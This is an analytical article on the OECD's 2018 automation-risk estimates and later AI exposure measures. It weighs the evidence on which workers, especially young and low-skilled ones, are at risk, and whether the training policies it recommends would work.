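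In September 2026, Karamanli (2026) still quoted the 27% figure in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, and added that some regions had much higher shares. By then the OECD had also published *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), which gives no share of jobs at risk. It compares what current AI systems can do with what each occupation requires in nine areas, including language, problem-solving, social interaction and manipulation. A smaller gap on the resulting "AI Capability Gap" index means higher exposure. The OECD intends the index for thinking about the next 5 to 10 years. It warns that the index does not predict automation or job loss, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

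| | 2018 estimate | 2022 measure | 2026 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Expert labels for 70 occupations | Expert ratings of about 100 skills and abilities | AI capabilities in nine areas |
| What receives a score | Each surveyed worker's job | Each occupation | Each occupation |
| What the score expresses | Probability that a job is automatable | How automatable the required skills are | Gap between AI and the job's requirements |
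| Headline figure | 14% of jobs at high risk | About 27% of employment in the riskiest occupations | No share of jobs |

The ranking of occupations has also changed. In the 2018 estimates, food preparation assistants had the highest risk of automation and office clerks were near the middle. In the 2026 index, AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing.

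## Which workers are at risk, and the case for training them

In almost every country that Nedelkoska and Quintini studied, the risk of automation falls as education, hourly pay, and scores on the survey's literacy and numeracy tests rise. According to the OECD's policy brief, a 10% higher risk goes with 4.3% lower hourly earnings on average. The brief suggests that automation may already be pushing wages down, but the link with pay is weak evidence for that, because the tasks that lower a worker's estimated risk, such as planning other people's work and negotiating, tend to pay well for reasons unrelated to automation.

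Quintini's slides report no extra risk from the new wave of automation for middle-skilled workers and no rise in risk for highly skilled ones. Economists who studied earlier waves of computerisation had often found that the middle of the labour market lost most, because computers were good at routine clerical and factory work, and some people expected AI to reach highly skilled work as well. The Business Council of British Columbia's summary of the paper, *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), adds that Nedelkoska and Quintini found no measurable harm from AI or automation to jobs that need a lot of education or depend on non-routine thinking.

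### Whether low-skilled workers are still the most exposed

The finding on skills depends heavily on the engineering bottlenecks identified in 2013. Seven of the formula's ten questions are about social tasks, which graduates tend to do more of at work. The result is still informative, since the survey could have shown that they don't. But the formula has no question about writing, programming or analysing data, so it can't assign a higher risk to workers who spend all day on these tasks when machines learn to do them.

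Measures of AI exposure rank occupations in almost the reverse order. In the OECD working paper *Who will be the workers most affected by AI*, Lane (2024) finds the highest exposure among IT professionals, managers, and science and engineering professionals. Cleaners, labourers and food preparation assistants have low exposure, although food preparation assistants had the highest risk of automation in the 2018 estimates. Exposure measures built in different ways agree only loosely, but professional and managerial work commonly ranks high.

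The two rankings can both be right, because exposure is different from replacement. Lane treats them separately and finds that the occupations most exposed to AI are not necessarily those at high risk of automation from all technologies. Lane also finds that this risk is still higher for workers with less education. Between 2012 and 2022, employment grew more in occupations with higher AI exposure, even after controlling for trade, offshoring and other technologies. But most of that decade came before generative AI was in wide use, so this growth is a poor guide to what more capable systems will do.

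Tests of finished work are more direct evidence of what AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, cite Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), who found that AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. AI agents did worse on whole projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, which tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, the best agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects. Newer agents have done much better.

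These results cast doubt on the view that AI won't reach highly skilled work, but they don't show that AI could replace the people who do it. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends when the client accepts the result, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing and deal with the consequences. Still, the low 2018 risk estimates for graduates seem less reliable than the high ones for kitchen and factory workers.

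### Young workers

The risk of automation is highest in teenagers' jobs, falls to its lowest point at about age 30 to 35, and then rises slowly to a smaller peak among older workers. According to MIT's summary, the youngest workers had the highest risk in every country except Russia. In British official figures quoted by Nesta, an innovation foundation, 15.7% of workers aged 20 to 24 were in high-risk jobs, compared with 1.3% of those aged 35 to 39. The pattern at older ages is less clear, and in Canada Frenette and Frank counted workers aged 55 and over among the groups at relatively high risk.

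Most of the youth peak comes from the jobs young people do, often entry-level work in shops and food service. The rest comes from differences within occupations. A 19-year-old shop assistant may spend the day at the till, while an older colleague with the same title also trains new staff and plans the shifts. The formula therefore gives the older colleague a lower risk.

Nedelkoska and Quintini thought automation was more likely to cause youth unemployment than early retirement, because the risk peaks much more sharply among young workers than among older ones. The Next Web's *Robots will eradicate teen jobs* (2018) quotes their main qualification, that young people change jobs more smoothly and in most countries have better skills than older people, but its headline leaves this out. The article's examples, such as a 97% probability of automation for cashiers, are also occupation-based figures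 that don't come from the paper.

The age pattern in risk is better established than the inference that it will lead to unemployment among the young. Students usually leave these jobs within a few years, and one who can't find summer work may simply go without. Older workers have more at stake when they lose a job and often have fewer alternatives, and between 2012 and 2019 their job tenure suffered more in risky occupations than younger workers' did. For the young, the more serious harm may be losing a first chance to learn how to work. That would explain why the paper stresses work experience during study, as Digital Journal reports in *OECD paper warns that automation puts 66 million jobs at risk*.

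Newer American data do show young workers doing worse than older ones, but in a different part of the labour market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to large language models and followed employment in each from November 2022 to June 2026.

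Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them.

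The 2018 finding was about student jobs and elementary work, which are at risk of automation in the model because they involve little planning, teaching or negotiating. The occupations in the American study include software development and customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge from formal education more easily than tacit knowledge from experience. If so, a degree protects new graduates less than the 2018 estimates imply.

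The study can't test the older mechanism because its sample leaves out part-time workers and under-represents shops, hotels and restaurants, where many students work. It also doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. The result holds when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, but it weakens when they control for education, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT. The same pattern is weaker in national surveys.

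The figures also don't measure unemployment. Some of the young people firms didn't hire for exposed jobs may have found work in the occupations that grew, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across the whole sample fell by only about 2%. So the new evidence supports the 2018 paper's warning that young workers could be hit first, but not its account of which young workers are at risk or why.

### The training gap

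The paper's best-known policy argument is that the workers most at risk get the least training. In Quintini's slides, workers in "fully automatable" jobs get four times less job-related training and 30 fewer hours of training a year. They were also more than three times less likely than workers in "non-automatable" jobs to have had any on-the-job training in the previous 12 months.

Strictly speaking, no worker belongs to either group, because a logistic formula never gives a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. The comparison therefore probably uses the two ends of a line fitted to all workers. That is a legitimate way to express the slope of a relationship, but it produces a larger contrast than comparing sizeable groups of real workers would.

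Comparisons of such groups show smaller gaps. *Nations must boost adult training in face of automation* (2019), a news report on a later OECD analysis, gives training rates of 40% for workers in the jobs most at risk and 59% for those at low risk. *Risk of Job Automation and Participation in Adult Education and Training* used Nedelkoska and Quintini's average risk for each occupation to compare participation in 14 European countries.

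| Groups compared | Kind of training | How much more common among low-risk workers |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-automatable" and "fully automatable" jobs | On-the-job | More than 3 times |
| Low-risk jobs and the jobs most at risk | Any the OECD counted | About 1.5 times |
| Occupations at low and high average risk, Scandinavia | Job-related | 1.5 times |
| Occupations at low and high average risk, Central and Eastern Europe | Job-related | 2 times |

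In the 14-country study, workers in riskier occupations were less likely to get training even after controls for education, age, gender and employment status. Education therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, although people with little schooling tend to have risky jobs and take part in less training whatever their job. The OECD (2019) found low-skilled adults 40 percentage points less likely than high-skilled adults to take part. The 14-country analysis left out people under 25 and anyone who had changed employer in the previous five years, so it doesn't cover the young workers with the highest risk.

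Part of the gap may also come from how the risk is measured. Teaching other people is one of the ten tasks that lower a worker's estimated risk. In a workplace where colleagues train one another, more people will report teaching and more will report being taught, which links low risk to training even if automation has no bearing on who gets trained.

### What the paper recommends and whether it would work

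Nedelkoska and Quintini call for retraining and social protection for the 14% of workers whose jobs are at high risk, and for stronger adult learning for the 32% whose work may change. In a more detailed set of slides, Quintini says governments should offer low-skilled adults larger subsidies and seek them out with information campaigns. They should make training easier to take up through paid or protected leave, flexible courses and recognition of what people already know, and share the cost with employers through levies and subsidies. People who lose their jobs need income support and help finding work in another occupation, and schools should teach the skills that employers will need. The mix of measures depends on the region, because one that is losing jobs needs new employers as well as retrained workers.

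The case for training assumes that it makes people's work harder to automate. Nedelkoska and Quintini's evidence includes a 2012 German survey, in which people who had retrained for a second qualification tended to have occupations with a lower risk of automation than their first. This is encouraging, but it covers only formal qualifications, and people who complete one may differ from those who never start.

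*Training, Automation, and Wages* (Falck, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used PIAAC data on more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries to make a more careful comparison. It compared workers within the same occupations and industries, and reweighted those without training to match the trained group on characteristics such as education and tested numeracy. Trained workers had a 4.7 percentage point lower risk of automation and 8.2% higher hourly wages. About one-fifth of the wage gain came from the lower risk.

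An effect of 4.7 points is modest, roughly the difference in risk between an IT professional and an IT technician. It would lower a job's risk from 72% to about 67%, just below the threshold for high risk. It may partly be a selection effect, if employers train the people they are about to promote to jobs with more planning and advising. Falck and colleagues found a similar relationship among Germans who were surveyed again three and a half years later, which makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Their measure of risk also draws on Frey and Osborne's work, so training seems to move people towards tasks that looked hard to automate in 2013.

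These results are mostly about people who have jobs, and retraining people who have lost theirs is a different problem. Falck and colleagues cite Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer (2021), who found that programmes for the unemployed were especially good at helping people from routine occupations find work. This supports the OECD paper's focus on workers in automatable jobs, but finding any job is easier than moving into a safe occupation at similar pay.

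Such a move can be expensive. An OECD study of occupation changes defines a "safe haven" as an occupation with a low or medium risk of automation that a worker can enter with little retraining, a moderate pay cut and limited waste of existing skills. It considers retraining of up to six months, up to one year and up to three years. Estimates of the cost of moving high-risk workers to safer occupations range from under 0.5% to 10% of one year's GDP. A government also needs to know which occupations are safe, and the weakness in the skill finding makes them harder to identify. A programme that relied on the 2018 ranking might retrain a kitchen worker for a junior office job just as firms were hiring fewer people for such jobs.

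Lowering barriers to training would help some people, but the 14-country study suggests the effect would be limited. Workers in high-risk occupations were less likely than others to say they had wanted training and missed it, so many wouldn't enrol even if courses were cheaper. Those who did report an obstacle more often cited lack of time, family duties or lack of employer support than cost, entry requirements or an inconvenient time and place. These findings favour training leave and direct outreach over lower fees.

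It also makes employers important, and Falck and colleagues found that training works best when the employer pays for at least part of it. Yet employers may have less reason to pay as they automate. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) found through an experiment that firms plan less training when generative AI takes over tasks. Less than one-third of the average reduction was in training for specialists that firms still needed. The rest reflected lower demand for the occupation.

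A levy that pays for training makes sense in the first case, because each firm may hope to hire people whom others have trained. In the second case, such a levy could prepare young people for jobs that no longer exist.

The OECD's recent advice still gives priority to adults with less education, but for a somewhat different reason. Lane thinks their main risk from AI is missing out on AI tools and the jobs that come with them, and recommends aiming AI training at people without a degree, women and older workers. She adds that some graduates, who gave little cause for concern in the 2018 paper, will need help moving to new jobs. In a brief on AI and skills, the OECD (2026) likewise asks governments to widen access to AI skills for workers at risk of falling behind and to share responsibility for retraining with employers and workers.

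The new reason has some support from employers. More than half of those in manufacturing and finance that had adopted AI told the OECD it had increased their need for highly educated workers. Their answers don't show that a short course in AI would get a low-skilled worker hired. The older concern also remains. MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026), which summarises another OECD report, says displacement is still a risk, particularly in routine and repetitive roles.

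The recommendation for schools is the hardest to test because its results take decades to appear. In its *Skills Outlook 2025*, the OECD (2025) finds that parents' education, immigrant background and where someone grew up are strongly associated with adult literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. This is a good reason to start building skills before people reach the labour market, but a weaker reason to design a curriculum around what machines can't yet do. Machines had begun to overcome the bottlenecks of 2013 while children who started school that year were still there.
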